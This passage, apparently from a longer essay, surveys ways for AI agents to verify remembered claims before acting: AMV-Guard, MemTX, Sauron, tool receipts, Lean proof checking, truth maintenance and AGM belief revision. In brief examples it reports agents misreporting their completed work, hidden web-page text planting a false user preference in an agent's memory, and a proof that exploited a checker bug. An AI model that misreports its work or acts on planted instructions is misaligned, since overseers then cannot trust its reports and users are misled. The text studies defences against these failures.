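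Piñeros Glasscock answers that memory doesn't always preserve knowledge, regardless of one's view about stakes. He describes a professor who learns a student's name and then suffers a head injury that makes her get most names wrong. If she happens to recall this student's name correctly, she is too lucky to count as knowing it. So a principle that memory preserves knowledge needs conditions on the moment of recall, and a defender of encroachment can include the stakes among them.

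An agent that reads "known" from its store and ships the surgical kit makes the mistake Memo should avoid. Both views of knowledge therefore lead to much the same design. The agent should store its credence and evidence beside the label, and weigh them against the consequences of each action before acting.

### When a check is worth its cost

The agent can also check the claim before deciding. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) worked out when it should. They describe an agent that stored a delivery address 60 days ago with a confidence of 0.72. It might reasonably send printed documents there without asking, but confirm the address before sending something valuable.

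Their starting point, which they credit to Ronald Howard's work of 1966, is that a check is worth nothing if it cannot change the decision. Suppose B has a 0.1 chance of being false, and a test gives the right answer 90% of the time whether or not the batch is sterile. The batch will pass with a probability of 0.82, which lowers the chance of contamination to about 0.012. It will fail with a probability of 0.18, which raises the chance to 0.5. The average is still 0.1:

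0.82 × 0.0122 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.1

If the agent will ship whatever the result, the test does not change its expected loss, and the agent wastes the fee. A program that scored checks by how much they reduced the expected loss of a fixed action would never run one. The *value of information* is instead the expected loss of the best decision now, minus both the cost of the check and the expected loss of the best decision afterwards.

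Suppose the test costs 1 and holding back costs 10. If the agent tests, ships after a pass and holds back after a failure, its expected cost is

1 + 0.82 × 0.0122L + 0.18 × 10 = 2.8 + 0.01L

Shipping at once costs 0.1L, which is lower when L is below 2.8/0.09, or about 31. Holding back at once costs 10, which is lower when L is above 720. The table gives the expected costs for several values of L, assuming that the agent makes the best decision after each test result:

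| Loss if contaminated (L) | Ship now | Test first | Hold back now | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 10 | Ship |
| 25 | 2.5 | 3.05 | 10 | Ship |
| 100 | 10 | 3.8 | 10 | Test |
| 500 | 50 | 7.8 | 10 | Test |
| 750 | 75 | 10.3 | 10 | Hold back |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 10 | Hold back |

If the possible loss is below 20, the agent would ship even after a failed test, because an even chance of that loss is, on average, less than the cost of holding back. If the possible loss is above 820, the agent would hold back even after a pass. Between 20 and 31, and between 720 and 820, the test result could change the decision, but the expected benefit would be less than the fee.

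The agent stops testing as the stakes rise only because the test is fallible. With a perfect test that costs less than 9, the agent should test however large the loss. At a loss of 1,000, one pass on the fallible test is not enough, but passing a second, independent test as well would reduce the chance of contamination to about 0.0014. A plan to run two tests, stopping if the first fails, has an expected cost of about 5.5. That calculation would be badly wrong if both tests used the same broken incubator.

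### How AMV-Guard decides

Wang and colleagues built these ideas into AMV-Guard, a program that sits between an agent's planning and its actions. ("AMV" stands for action-conditioned memory verification.) It examines only actions that change something, such as sending a message, in the following steps:

1. It lists the action's *premises*, meaning whatever must be true for the action to be possible, correctly addressed and permitted. A language model proposes some, and fixed rules based on each tool's specification add others.
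2. It estimates the chance that each remembered claim is wrong. A statistical model, trained on earlier cases and then calibrated, uses the claim's age, its source and any conflicting claims. The language model's own confidence is only one of the inputs.
3. It assigns a loss to each kind of failure, such as reaching the wrong recipient or violating a policy.
4. It calculates the value of each available check and runs the best one if its value is positive. It then updates its estimates and calculates again. If no single check is worthwhile, it looks for a useful pair.
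5. When no further check is worth its cost, it either proceeds or abstains. To proceed, the expected loss must be no more than the cost of abstaining or a separate fixed limit, and in the main experiment the chance of serious harm could not exceed 5%.

If a premise that an action requires is at least 95% likely to be false after a check, AMV-Guard returns the action to the agent, which can propose another.

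The first step avoids checking claims that are merely related to the task. A search of the clinic's memory for the school's order might return both the school's address and a claim about the sterility of batch 7. Only an error in the address would do much harm, so only the address needs checking.

### Results in two simulated environments

Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard mainly in ToolSandbox, where an agent uses simulated messaging and device-setting tools. They let the agent store what it had observed, and then in many cases secretly changed something, such as a setting it remembered. The main test had 640 cases, each run three times. "Fixed plan" in the table is a version of the system with the same estimates that doesn't choose its checks afresh after each result:

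| Method | Harmful at the gate | Average cost of checks | Coverage | Tasks completed | Raw harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always proceed | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% | 68.8% |
| Always verify | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 28.0% |
| Fixed plan | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% | 72.3% | 6.8% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% | 7.0% |

AMV-Guard spent 34% less on checks than the fixed plan. Its *coverage*, the share of cases in which the agent carried out an action that the gate had approved, was 44%. AMV-Guard let through every safe action that the agent first proposed, but two thirds of those first proposals were harmful. In another 32% of cases the agent finished without carrying out an approved action after being told what was wrong, and in the remaining 24% the gate blocked the action.

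The 0% figure for harm at the gate excludes the 6.25% of cases in which the agent misunderstood the task or proposed the wrong action from the start, while the figure for raw harm includes them. For example, a gate that checks whether an address is current won't detect that the agent is writing to the wrong person.

AMV-Guard also reduced the cost of checks with two other language models, but its other results did not always improve. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, checks cost 59% less than under the fixed plan, but the share of completed tasks fell from 74.8% to 70.2% and raw harm rose from 14.3% to 15.8%.

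Results were weaker in AppWorld, a second simulation with 100 tasks, each run with both current and outdated memories. This test used only the decision rule, without the step that lists separate premises. Harm at the gate was 7.9%, compared with 18.9% when the agent always proceeded, and raw harm was 10%. The gate approved only 71% of the safe actions, and the agent completed 28% of the tasks, down from 35.5% without a gate. Checks used 21% fewer resources than under the fixed plan. These figures are imprecise because there were so few tasks.

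Two further experiments show how much the gate relies on its inputs. When Wang and colleagues replaced the calibrated estimates with raw confidence scores, a single pass through the gate ran no checks and allowed harmful actions in 66% of cases. They also varied the loss while keeping the action and evidence the same. With a high loss, the gate ran checks in 63% of cases and allowed no harmful actions. With a medium loss, it ran checks in only 16% and allowed harmful actions in 64%. So if the clinic enters too low a loss for an infected patient, the gate may follow its rule correctly and still allow the kit to ship.

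The list of premises can also be incomplete, and AMV-Guard can't check a premise that isn't on it. If "the seals stayed intact after sampling" is missing from the list for batch 7, the gate could approve the surgical kit after confirming everything else. With tools or data formats that weren't in its training, the system missed 4% to 8% of the critical premises, and harm at the gate rose from 0% to between 8% and 15%.

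## Validation steps before a claim is marked as known

AMV-Guard checks a remembered claim shortly before an agent acts on it. An agent can also check a claim earlier, before storing it as something later work may build on. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MemTX* that current memory systems skip this earlier check, so an agent can act on any claim as soon as it is stored. Their program, MemTX, sits between the agent and its memory and admits claims in stages.

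### How MemTX admits a claim

Suppose the clinic's agent reads the certificate for batch 7 and is about to store B, the claim that the batch is sterile. MemTX stores B along with its source, a number for the source's authority, the agent's confidence, the period for which B holds, a list of who may read it, and links to the claims that support it.

A record can move through five states: raw, tentative, validated, committed and action-safe. While B is tentative, other agents normally can't see it. Once it is committed, they can build on it, so it is in effect marked as known. Before committing a record, MemTX runs four checks in this order:

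1. **Evidence.** The agent's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source's authority is at least 0.9. Users, the system itself and highly trusted tools have that much authority.
2. **Validity.** The current time must fall within the period for which the claim holds.
3. **Conflict.** MemTX compares the claim with stored claims about the same property of the same thing. If a rival claim was committed after the agent started its task, MemTX rejects the new one as out of date, whatever its authority. Otherwise the source with more authority wins. If two sources have equal authority, a person has to decide.
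4. **Dependencies.** No claim that the new one rests on, directly or indirectly, may be awaiting revocation.

MemTX quarantines a record that fails validation and notes the reason. A record that passes becomes "committed". It becomes "action-safe" only if the developer's settings classify the task as having effects outside the system. The agent can't change that setting.

The forged certificate would pass all four checks because the agent is confident in it, it has not expired, nothing in the store contradicts it, and nobody has revoked anything it depends on. The checks compare the record with other records or with its attached numbers, but they don't involve contacting the maker or testing the batch. They are good at catching other errors, such as an old delivery record that arrives late and overwrites a correction.

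A separate gate blocks actions that the agent can't undo, such as sending out a surgical kit, while any claim that appeared since the task began, including the agent's own, is still tentative. For tasks with outside effects, the gate also requires at least one action-safe record in the part of the store the agent is using.

If someone later revokes C, the claim that the certificate is valid, MemTX follows the links to everything that rests on it and treats each item according to its type:

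- It revokes beliefs, including B and S, the claim that the kit may be shipped.
- It quarantines summaries, profiles and shared copies until the agent can rebuild them from other sources.
- It logs an action that the agent can undo as one to be reversed, and any other action as a "leaked" effect.

This repair can remove too much. MemTX deactivates everything downstream of a revoked record, so it removes B even if the laboratory's pass also supports B. The repair can also remove too little, because it follows only the links that the agent recorded. If a kit has leaked, the log can record this, but someone still has to call the hospital to get the kit back.

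### How well MemTX worked

Li and colleagues wrote 90 test cases, with 60 traps and 30 controls in which the agent ought to act. The traps cover six types of failure, including corrupted tool results, late writes and private records that leak into shared ones. A harder set of 56 cases, 40 of them traps, combines several failures in one case. They compared MemTX with eight alternatives: their own versions of five published systems, and three of those with one MemTX feature added. The best overall was Cordon, a system that groups an agent's tool calls into transactions, with MemTX's cascading revocation added:

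| Model | MemTX, 90 cases | Cordon with revocation, 90 cases | MemTX, 56 cases | Cordon with revocation, 56 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 39.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% |

With GPT-5.5, MemTX and Cordon with revocation were statistically tied on the main set. But in 24 further episodes about refunds, MemTX never led to an irreversible action based on a wrong value with any of the five models, while Cordon with revocation did so in 17% to 25% of them. These results favour MemTX partly by design, because the same people built the system and the tests, and they designed the harder set so that each type of trap depends on one of MemTX's components.

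Li and colleagues also removed components one at a time. Removing the conflict check, the rule that a claim inherits its sources' privacy restrictions, or the cascading repair lowered success on the main set by about 11 percentage points. Removing the evidence check didn't affect success and only made MemTX run more conflict checks. Removing the dependency check made no difference either, because the conflict check already rejects a claim derived directly from a revoked one. Confidence thresholds from 0.3 to 0.6 all gave the same safety results, and higher ones began to block legitimate claims, so the tests give little reason to prefer a threshold of 0.6 to a lower one in that range.

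Two types of trap in the harder set exposed gaps. In one, the agent copies private content into a shared summary without recording where it came from, then acts on the summary. Every system failed every such case with every model, because there was no recorded source to check. In the other, MemTX correctly rejects an outdated claim, and the agent tries again in a new transaction. The rival claim is now older than the transaction, so the outdated claim no longer counts as late and can win if its source has more authority. With three of the five models, the retry got past every system.

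### What the machine-checked guarantees cover

Li and colleagues used a program to test whether MemTX always follows its own rules. The program checked 5.5 million possible states of a small system, with four records and three simultaneous transactions, over up to ten steps. It also ran 10,000 random sequences. The checks exposed one bug, in which an aborted transaction did not trigger a repair, and found no violations in the final version.

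Within those limits, the gate blocks what it should, every recorded descendant of a revoked claim becomes inactive, and no committed claim rests on a revoked one. This is strong evidence that the program is correct, but it doesn't prove correctness for stores of every size.

The guarantee about the gate is also weaker than it sounds, because the gate requires an action-safe record but not necessarily one that the action relies on. For example, a well-checked claim about surgical gloves could satisfy this requirement when the agent ships a kit from batch 7. The main experiments with language models never used the requirement, because their stores started without any action-safe records.

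### What each kind of check can establish

MemTX decides whether a claim has been handled properly. To find out whether B is true, the agent needs checks that bring in information from elsewhere, and these differ in what a pass can show:

| Check | What a pass can establish | How B could still be false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reread the cited source | The source contains the claim | The source is forged or mistaken |
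| Run a tool | The tool returned this result | The laboratory's incubator was broken |
| Ask the same model again | The model's answer is stable | The model repeats its mistake |
| Ask a different model | The answer isn't peculiar to one model | Both models read the same forged certificate |
| Find an independent source | Separate evidence supports the claim | Both sources share a hidden fault |
| Check a formal proof | The conclusion follows from the premises | A premise is false |

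Comparing words is the least computationally demanding way to recheck a source. In *MemTxn*, a different system despite the similar name, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) accept a new value only if the cited passage appears in the source and contains all the value's words in the same order. They tested this rule on 60 correct values and 179 that they had altered by inserting a negation, reordering words or making substitutions. The rule made no mistakes, while a Qwen language model doing the same job accepted 72 of the altered values and rejected three correct ones.

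The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the alterations were exactly the types the rule forbids. The rule would reject "free of live bacteria" if the source read "sterile", although the meaning is the same. It would also accept "sterile" from a passage that read "not sterile", because leaving out a word keeps the others in order.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a program that judges whether an agent has done its task properly. One part of Sauron searches the agent's log and files and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its evidence. A separate part opens the evidence and checks the claim against it. It compares exact values mechanically, and for anything that needs interpretation it calls a language model that is given only the claim and the passage. Sauron accepts a verdict only if the verified claims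 support it. In one example, an agent had announced that a spending report was up to date, but the report listed an Amazon total of $1,147, while the total in the account data was $1,832.48.

Sanayei and colleagues tested the checker Sauron on 2,586 human judgements about 100 tasks. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of real failures that a checker catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron scored 0.96 and the best existing checker scored 0.92. A checker that read only the agent's final message scored 0.65, so the agent's own account of its work was a poor substitute for the log. When the researchers planted failures in other tasks, Sauron caught 97% of those failures and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions.

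Logs are useful evidence only if the agent can't forge them. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, in which the software that runs each tool writes a receipt and signs it with a key the model can't access. If the agent reports five emails and the receipt records three, the mismatch is obvious. On 1,800 invented scenarios, NabaOS detected 91% of the errors Basu had inserted and wrongly flagged 4% of clean answers. The true detection rate may be nearer 87%, the average of the rates Basu gives for six equally common types of error. Even answers that passed every check were wrong 1.3% of the time, mostly because the tool itself had returned bad data.

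### Asking a model to check itself

Basu also tried asking the same model twice and flagging any differences. This caught 45% of the errors. It also flagged 12% of the correct answers, because a model may word a correct answer differently the second time.

*Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) cites two 2024 studies that found language models can't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and often make their answers worse by trying. Newer models may well be better at this. A model can catch an arithmetic error by rechecking its work, but not a forgery it has already accepted.

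Assigning roles to several copies of a model doesn't solve this problem. In Eze's system, one copy of DeepSeek-R1 argues for a scientific claim, another argues against it and a third decides, all using published abstracts. The copies disputed more claims when their instructions differed more. But the measured hallucination rate was 21.7%, compared with 25.9% for a single critic, and with only 40 hypotheses, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

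The debate stops when few claims change between rounds. In 36 of the 40 runs, this happened after the first round because the system's requests for clarification had received only an empty reply. In 77.5% of the runs, more than 30% of the claims were still unresolved at the end. A model's conclusions can therefore stop changing because it receives no new information.

A checker that uses a different model from the searcher is more likely to make different mistakes, and Eze cites a 2023 system in which mixing models improved reasoning. This helps with errors from a model's training or reasoning, but not with a forged document. Sauron instead restricts what the checker sees so that the searcher's reasoning can't influence it. Each comparison used one main model throughout.

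### Why independence matters

Suppose the agent starts with even odds on B and consults a source that reports "sterile" for 80% of sterile batches and 20% of contaminated ones. A report of "sterile" is then four times as likely if B is true, so it multiplies the odds by 4. A second source of the same quality may add a lot or nothing:

| Evidence for B | Odds | Credence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
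| One source | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Two independent sources | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| Two sources that copied the same certificate | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Two sources, with an even chance that the second copied the first | 6 to 1 | 0.86 |

A copy agrees with the original whether or not the batch is sterile, so it leaves the odds unchanged. In the last row, the second source agrees with the first with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the batch is sterile, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is contaminated. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so the agreement raises the odds that the batch is sterile from 4:1 to 6:1.

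An agent can easily produce such copies itself. It might summarise the certificate in a delivery note, summarise the note in a supplier profile, and later find three records that agree. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, call this *false corroboration*. Their remedy is to trace each record back to its original sources, or *roots*. Two records u and v count as independent only if each has at least one accepted root and they have none in common:

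Roots(u) ≠ ∅, Roots(v) ≠ ∅ and Roots(u) ∩ Roots(v) = ∅

This test would count the three records as one source. It would detect that two laboratories had used the same faulty incubator, or that one website had copied another without linking to it, only if someone had recorded the connection. Separate roots are therefore necessary for independence but don't guarantee it.

Collecting more documents does not always improve a verdict. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 406 molecular biology claims that expert databases had accepted or rejected. The model agreed with the experts 60.3% of the time when given one abstract they had cited, but only 52.2% of the time when given five abstracts from an ordinary search. In both conditions it rejected too many claims because it treated a failure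 to find support as evidence against them.

Ai and colleagues did better with an agent that extracted facts from papers, stored each with its source, and used those facts to decide what to look for next. The agent agreed with the experts 80% and 78% of the time on the two sets of claims.

### Keeping observations, reports and guesses apart

He and Yu also want an agent to record what kind of claim each record holds. Their system separates three groups:

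- observations and attributed reports, which need a verified origin
- interpretations and beliefs, which the agent has derived from other records
- hypotheses, unverified search results and whatever the model produces from its training

An agent may use a hypothesis to form further hypotheses, but it can't turn anything based on a hypothesis into an observation or a report. For batch 7, the arrival of a document with a certain serial number is an observation, "the maker certifies the batch" is at most a report, and B is an inference. Verifying a message's origin shows only who sent it, so even a genuine report may be false.

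Without these labels, an agent can start treating a guess as a fact as it summarises its own notes. He and Yu imagine a web page with hidden text stating that the user wants their data made public. The agent includes this in a summary of the user's preferences, and weeks later it tells the user that they asked for their data to be made public.

Before the agent makes a statement about its user or its own history, the system looks for support and returns "supported", "unknown" or "unavailable". It can add that the records conflict or are out of date. The system never treats "unknown" as "false", which avoids the mistake Sonnet 4.6 made with the biology claims. He and Yu tested the rules on 24 cases they wrote themselves. The system blocked or qualified all 19 unsafe statements and allowed all five supported ones, while a simpler rule that only labelled each record's source let through 18 of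 the 19. The test used no language model, so it shows only that the rules work when the labels are right.

NabaOS has the model label each statement with a category, such as tool output, inference or cited source, drawn from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy. It detected 82% of inferences presented as facts and 94% of invented tool calls. Invented calls are easier to detect because a receipt can reveal them even if the model labels them wrongly.

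### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics allows the strongest validation. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such checking usually requires a computer. In Lean, the system that most recent AI proofs use, a program called the *kernel* checks every step.

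On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper for people to read (Torres, *No. 035*, 2026). The next day, the Lean community certified that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. Its announcement expressed "full confidence" in the proof (Slashdot, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026). Validating the proof didn't require anyone to understand the argument, and hardly anyone did at that point.

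According to Torres, the community's checks matched four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

Software can do most of the work on the last three, but people have to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one. This was unusually easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Loeffler and Stoll had already published a formal statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. When an AI system writes both the statement and the proof, someone has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard notes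 in his Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that nobody had yet run these tests on them systematically.

A valid Lean proof doesn't show that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that an AI system translating a written proof succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result, even if the system has changed the argument. They report that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In such a case the formal theorem is proved, but a reader who wants to rely on a step in the paper still has to check that step.

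The kernel can also be wrong. In July 2026, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, passed Lean's kernel because of a bug. It also passed nanoda, an independently written checker. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the proof exploited an unrelated bug in a week-old version of nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had adapted that part from Lean's code, so it was not an independent check on this point. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the bug report.

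Some mathematicians think that even a correct check does not give them knowledge. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. A reliabilist could reply that he may already know they are true, since Lean very rarely accepts a false theorem. Friedman's standard is closer to understanding, and an agent can rely on a theorem without understanding it.

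Few of the clinic's claims can be validated this way. A formal proof could show that S follows from B and the shipping rules, but whether B is true depends on what happened to the batch.

### Delays and wrongly blocked claims

Checks vary widely in speed and price. NabaOS adds about 12 milliseconds to an answer, or 200 to 500 milliseconds if it has to fetch web pages again, while asking the model a second time adds three to five seconds. Sauron cost about $3 per task with GPT-5.6 Sol and took 17 minutes to grade ten tasks one after another. That much time and money is acceptable for an audit or a surgical kit, but hardly for every line in a delivery note.

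Even a low rate of false alarms can waste a lot of time when most claims are true. If 10 of every 1,000 claims at the clinic were false, a checker as good as Sauron was on the planted failures would flag about 10 false claims and about 20 true ones. Staff would find nothing wrong with about two thirds of the flagged claims they reviewed.

A strict gate causes the most additional failures when the store is new. When Li and colleagues treated every task as having outside effects and started with stores that held no action-safe claims, MemTX failed 13 to 17 more of the 56 harder cases with each model. With stores whose claims had already passed through the stages, it failed at most two more. Applying the strict setting only to tasks that called for an irreversible action limited the additional failures with new stores to at most four of the 90 main cases. The clinic could expect the most unnecessary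 delays in its first weeks, and could shorten them by having staff verify its most important claims before the agent starts work.

An agent can also avoid mistakes by leaving claims undecided. Ai and colleagues' agent judged claims about unstable atomic nuclei. It agreed with the experts on 52% of them, disagreed on 12% and gave no verdict on 36%, which someone else would have to settle.

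## Deciding which beliefs to give up

Some false claims will pass every check that an agent runs. When the agent discovers one, it has to decide which other beliefs to give up too. Programmers in the 1970s built systems that recorded the reasons for each belief and dropped the belief when its reasons failed. In the 1980s, philosophers and logicians asked instead how to remove a belief while changing as little else as possible.

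### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Jon Doyle's *truth maintenance system*, published in 1979, works alongside a *problem solver*, the program that draws the inferences. The problem solver passes each inference to the truth maintenance system, which works out which claims currently have support (de Kleer, *An Assumption-based TMS*, 1986). The truth maintenance system treats claims as bare symbols, so it can follow a link from C to B without any information about certificates or sterility.

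Each claim has a node that is *in* if the system holds the claim and *out* if it doesn't. A claim that is out is not necessarily false, and its negation has a separate node. A node is in if it has a valid *justification*. Each justification has an in-list and an out-list, and it is valid when every claim on the in-list is in and every claim on the out-list is out. The out-list lets the system accept a claim by default until it learns of a specific problem.

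For batch 7, the agent might record these justifications:

| Claim | In-list | Out-list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C: the certificate is valid | The file contains a certificate | The certificate is a forgery |
| T: the laboratory passed the batch | The laboratory sent a pass | The laboratory withdrew the pass |
| B: the batch is sterile | C | (empty) |
| B: the batch is sterile | T | The incubator was broken |
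| S: the kit may be shipped | B | The maker recalled the batch |

The broken incubator is an undercutting defeater on the out-list for the step from T to B. Learning that the incubator is broken therefore blocks that step without retracting T.

In outline, when a node changes, the system marks as undecided every node whose current support depends on it, directly or indirectly. It then looks for undecided nodes that have a valid justification from nodes it has already settled, marks them "in", and repeats until it finds no more. It marks the remaining undecided nodes "out".

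Suppose B rests on C, and the agent learns that the certificate is a forgery. C goes out, and B and S become undecided. T is still in and nobody has reported a broken incubator, so B comes back in through T, which brings S back in. MemTX would have revoked both B and S. If the laboratory then withdraws its pass, T goes out, B has no valid justification left, and B and S go out. If the forgery report later proves mistaken, C, B and S come back in, and the agent doesn't have to repeat any inference.

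The undecided stage matters when two beliefs support each other. Suppose the agent once inferred from B that the dealer sells sound stock, and later recorded that belief as a reason for B. After C and T go out, each belief is still justified by the other. A program that only checked whether each belief still had a reason would keep both. Doyle's system first marks both as undecided. Neither then has support from a settled node, so both go out.

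### Finding the assumption behind a contradiction

The problem solver can also mark a combination of claims as contradictory. Suppose the laboratory has not yet reported, so B rests on C alone. A nurse cultures a sample and bacteria grow. The agent infers that the batch is contaminated, and the out-list of that inference contains "someone mishandled the sample". The agent now believes both B and not-B.

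The system follows the justifications back from the contradiction to the *assumptions* behind it, which Doyle defines as nodes whose current support depends on something being out. The two assumptions here are C, which depends on nobody having reported a forgery, and not-B, which depends on nobody having reported mishandling. The system picks one as the culprit and adds a justification for a claim on that assumption's out-list. If it picks C, the agent comes to believe that the certificate is a forgery, and its reason is that the batch is contaminated. If it picks not-B, the agent comes to believe that someone mishandled the sample.

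Both conclusions may be wrong, since a genuine certificate can accompany a batch whose seal failed later. The system could not reach that explanation because the step from C to B has an empty out-list. It can give up only what the designer has listed as open to doubt, and the records don't determine which of those candidates to choose.

This search, which programmers call *dependency-directed backtracking*, still saves a lot of work. De Kleer gives a small puzzle with three two-way choices. Trying every combination takes 24 slow calculations. Ordinary backtracking, which always undoes the latest choice, takes 14, and de Kleer shows that eight of those would be unnecessary if the program recorded what each result depended on.

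Out-lists can make a consistent labelling impossible. If a claim's only justification has that same claim on its out-list, the claim should be in when it is out and out when it is in. De Kleer writes that such loops can make the program run forever and that detecting them takes a lot of computation.

### De Kleer's assumption-based version

Johan de Kleer wanted to diagnose faulty electronic circuits, which meant comparing several incompatible explanations at once. Doyle's system keeps only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer's *assumption-based* system instead gives each claim a *label* that lists the sets of assumptions from which the claim follows. An assumption is something the agent has decided to accept as a starting point.

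If C and T are the assumptions for batch 7, B has the label

{C}, {T}

because either is enough, and S has the same label. If the step from T to B also needs the assumption W, that the incubator worked, the label becomes

{C}, {T, W}

To find out whether B still holds without C, the agent checks whether any set in B's label contains only assumptions it still accepts, which requires no relabeling. Beliefs that support each other are not a problem either, because labels contain only assumptions and mutual support does not add any.

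The system keeps each label *sound* (the claim follows from every set listed), *complete* (every consistent set of assumptions that yields the claim contains a listed set), *consistent* (no listed set leads to a contradiction) and *minimal* (no listed set contains another). Since {C} is already listed for B, the system would never list {C, T} as well.

When assumptions conflict, the system records them as a *nogood*, a set that can't all be true, and removes any set containing it from every label. Let N be the assumption that the nurse's culture is sound, from which not-B follows. The nogoods are {C, N} and {T, W, N}. The system can still draw conclusions from C and from N separately, as long as it doesn't combine them. This suits diagnosis, but the clinic must either ship the kit or hold it back, so its agent still has to choose which assumptions to act on.

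Labels can also become very long. Suppose a kit has ten parts, each with a certificate and a laboratory pass, and either document is enough to show that the part is sterile. The claim that the whole kit is sterile then follows from 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sets of documents, one for each way of choosing a document per part. With 30 parts, there are more than a billion. Doyle's system would need only two justifications for each part and one for the kit.

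Provan (1988), in *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems*, proved that for almost all sets of rules, the work of producing the labels grows exponentially with the number of assumptions, even though finding one consistent set of beliefs takes time proportional to the size of the input. Assembling the labels into complete solutions is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Provan concluded that even moderately large problems would need restructuring first. An agent with thousands of remembered claims could hardly treat each as a separate assumption, but it could use labels for the few that a high-stakes decision depends on.

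### Minimal change: the AGM theory

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson were studying changes in legal codes in the early 1980s, while Peter Gärdenfors was working on conditional sentences. Their joint theory, known as AGM after their initials, appeared in 1985 in *On the logic of theory change*. It concerns what a set of beliefs should look like after a change, regardless of how a program stores them.

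Suppose the agent holds three beliefs about a crate:

- m: the maker shipped it on Monday.
- v: the courier's vans ran normally.
- r: if the maker ships on Monday and the vans run normally, the crate arrives by Wednesday.

These imply w, that the crate arrived by Wednesday. On Thursday a porter finds that it never came. At least one of m, v and r must therefore be given up, but logic does not determine which.

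AGM puts limits on the choice. Its *postulates* for contraction use the earlier notation, with K for the agent's beliefs, ÷ for retracting and + for adding. Cn(K) stands for everything that follows from K:

| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closure | The agent still accepts whatever follows from its beliefs | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) |
| Inclusion | Retracting adds no beliefs | K ÷ p ⊆ K |
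| Vacuity | Retracting something the agent doesn't believe changes nothing | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K |
| Success | p goes, unless it is a logical truth | If p is not a logical truth, then p ∉ K ÷ p |
| Recovery | Adding p back restores every lost belief | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p |
| Extensionality | Only the content of p matters, not its wording | If p and q are equivalent, then K ÷ p = K ÷ q |
| Conjunctive overlap | What survives retracting p and also survives retracting q survives retracting "p and q" | (K ÷ p) ∩ (K ÷ q) ⊆ K ÷ (p ∧ q) |
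| Conjunctive inclusion | If retracting "p and q" removes p, it removes at least what retracting p would | If p ∉ K ÷ (p ∧ q), then K ÷ (p ∧ q) ⊆ K ÷ p |

Dropping any one of m, v or r can satisfy all eight postulates. The postulates exclude careless methods, such as giving up every belief about the crate.

### Choosing what survives

One way to contract K is to start by listing the *remainders*, the largest parts of K that don't imply the retracted claim. If we look only at the three beliefs about the crate, the remainders are {m, v}, {m, r} and {v, r}.

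Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied contractions that keep exactly one remainder. When the set of beliefs includes all its consequences, such a contraction keeps too much. If the agent then accepts that the crate did not arrive, it will have an opinion on every question its language can express, including whether it is raining in Lisbon. Keeping only what all the remainders share removes too much. If the agent then accepts that the crate did not arrive, it will believe only that and what follows from it.

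*Partial meet contraction* lies between the two. A selection function γ picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps what those have in common. With K ⊥ p for the set of remainders,

K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ p)

If the agent judges {m, v} and {m, r} equally good and better than {v, r}, it keeps m and suspends judgement on v and r. The methods that satisfy the postulates from closure to extensionality are exactly the partial meet contractions. The two postulates about conjunctions also require γ to follow a consistent ranking.

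The ranking can also apply to the beliefs themselves. Gärdenfors and Makinson called this ranking *epistemic entrenchment*. The more entrenched a belief is, the less willing the agent is to give it up. When the agent retracts p, it keeps a belief q if "p or q" is more entrenched than p.
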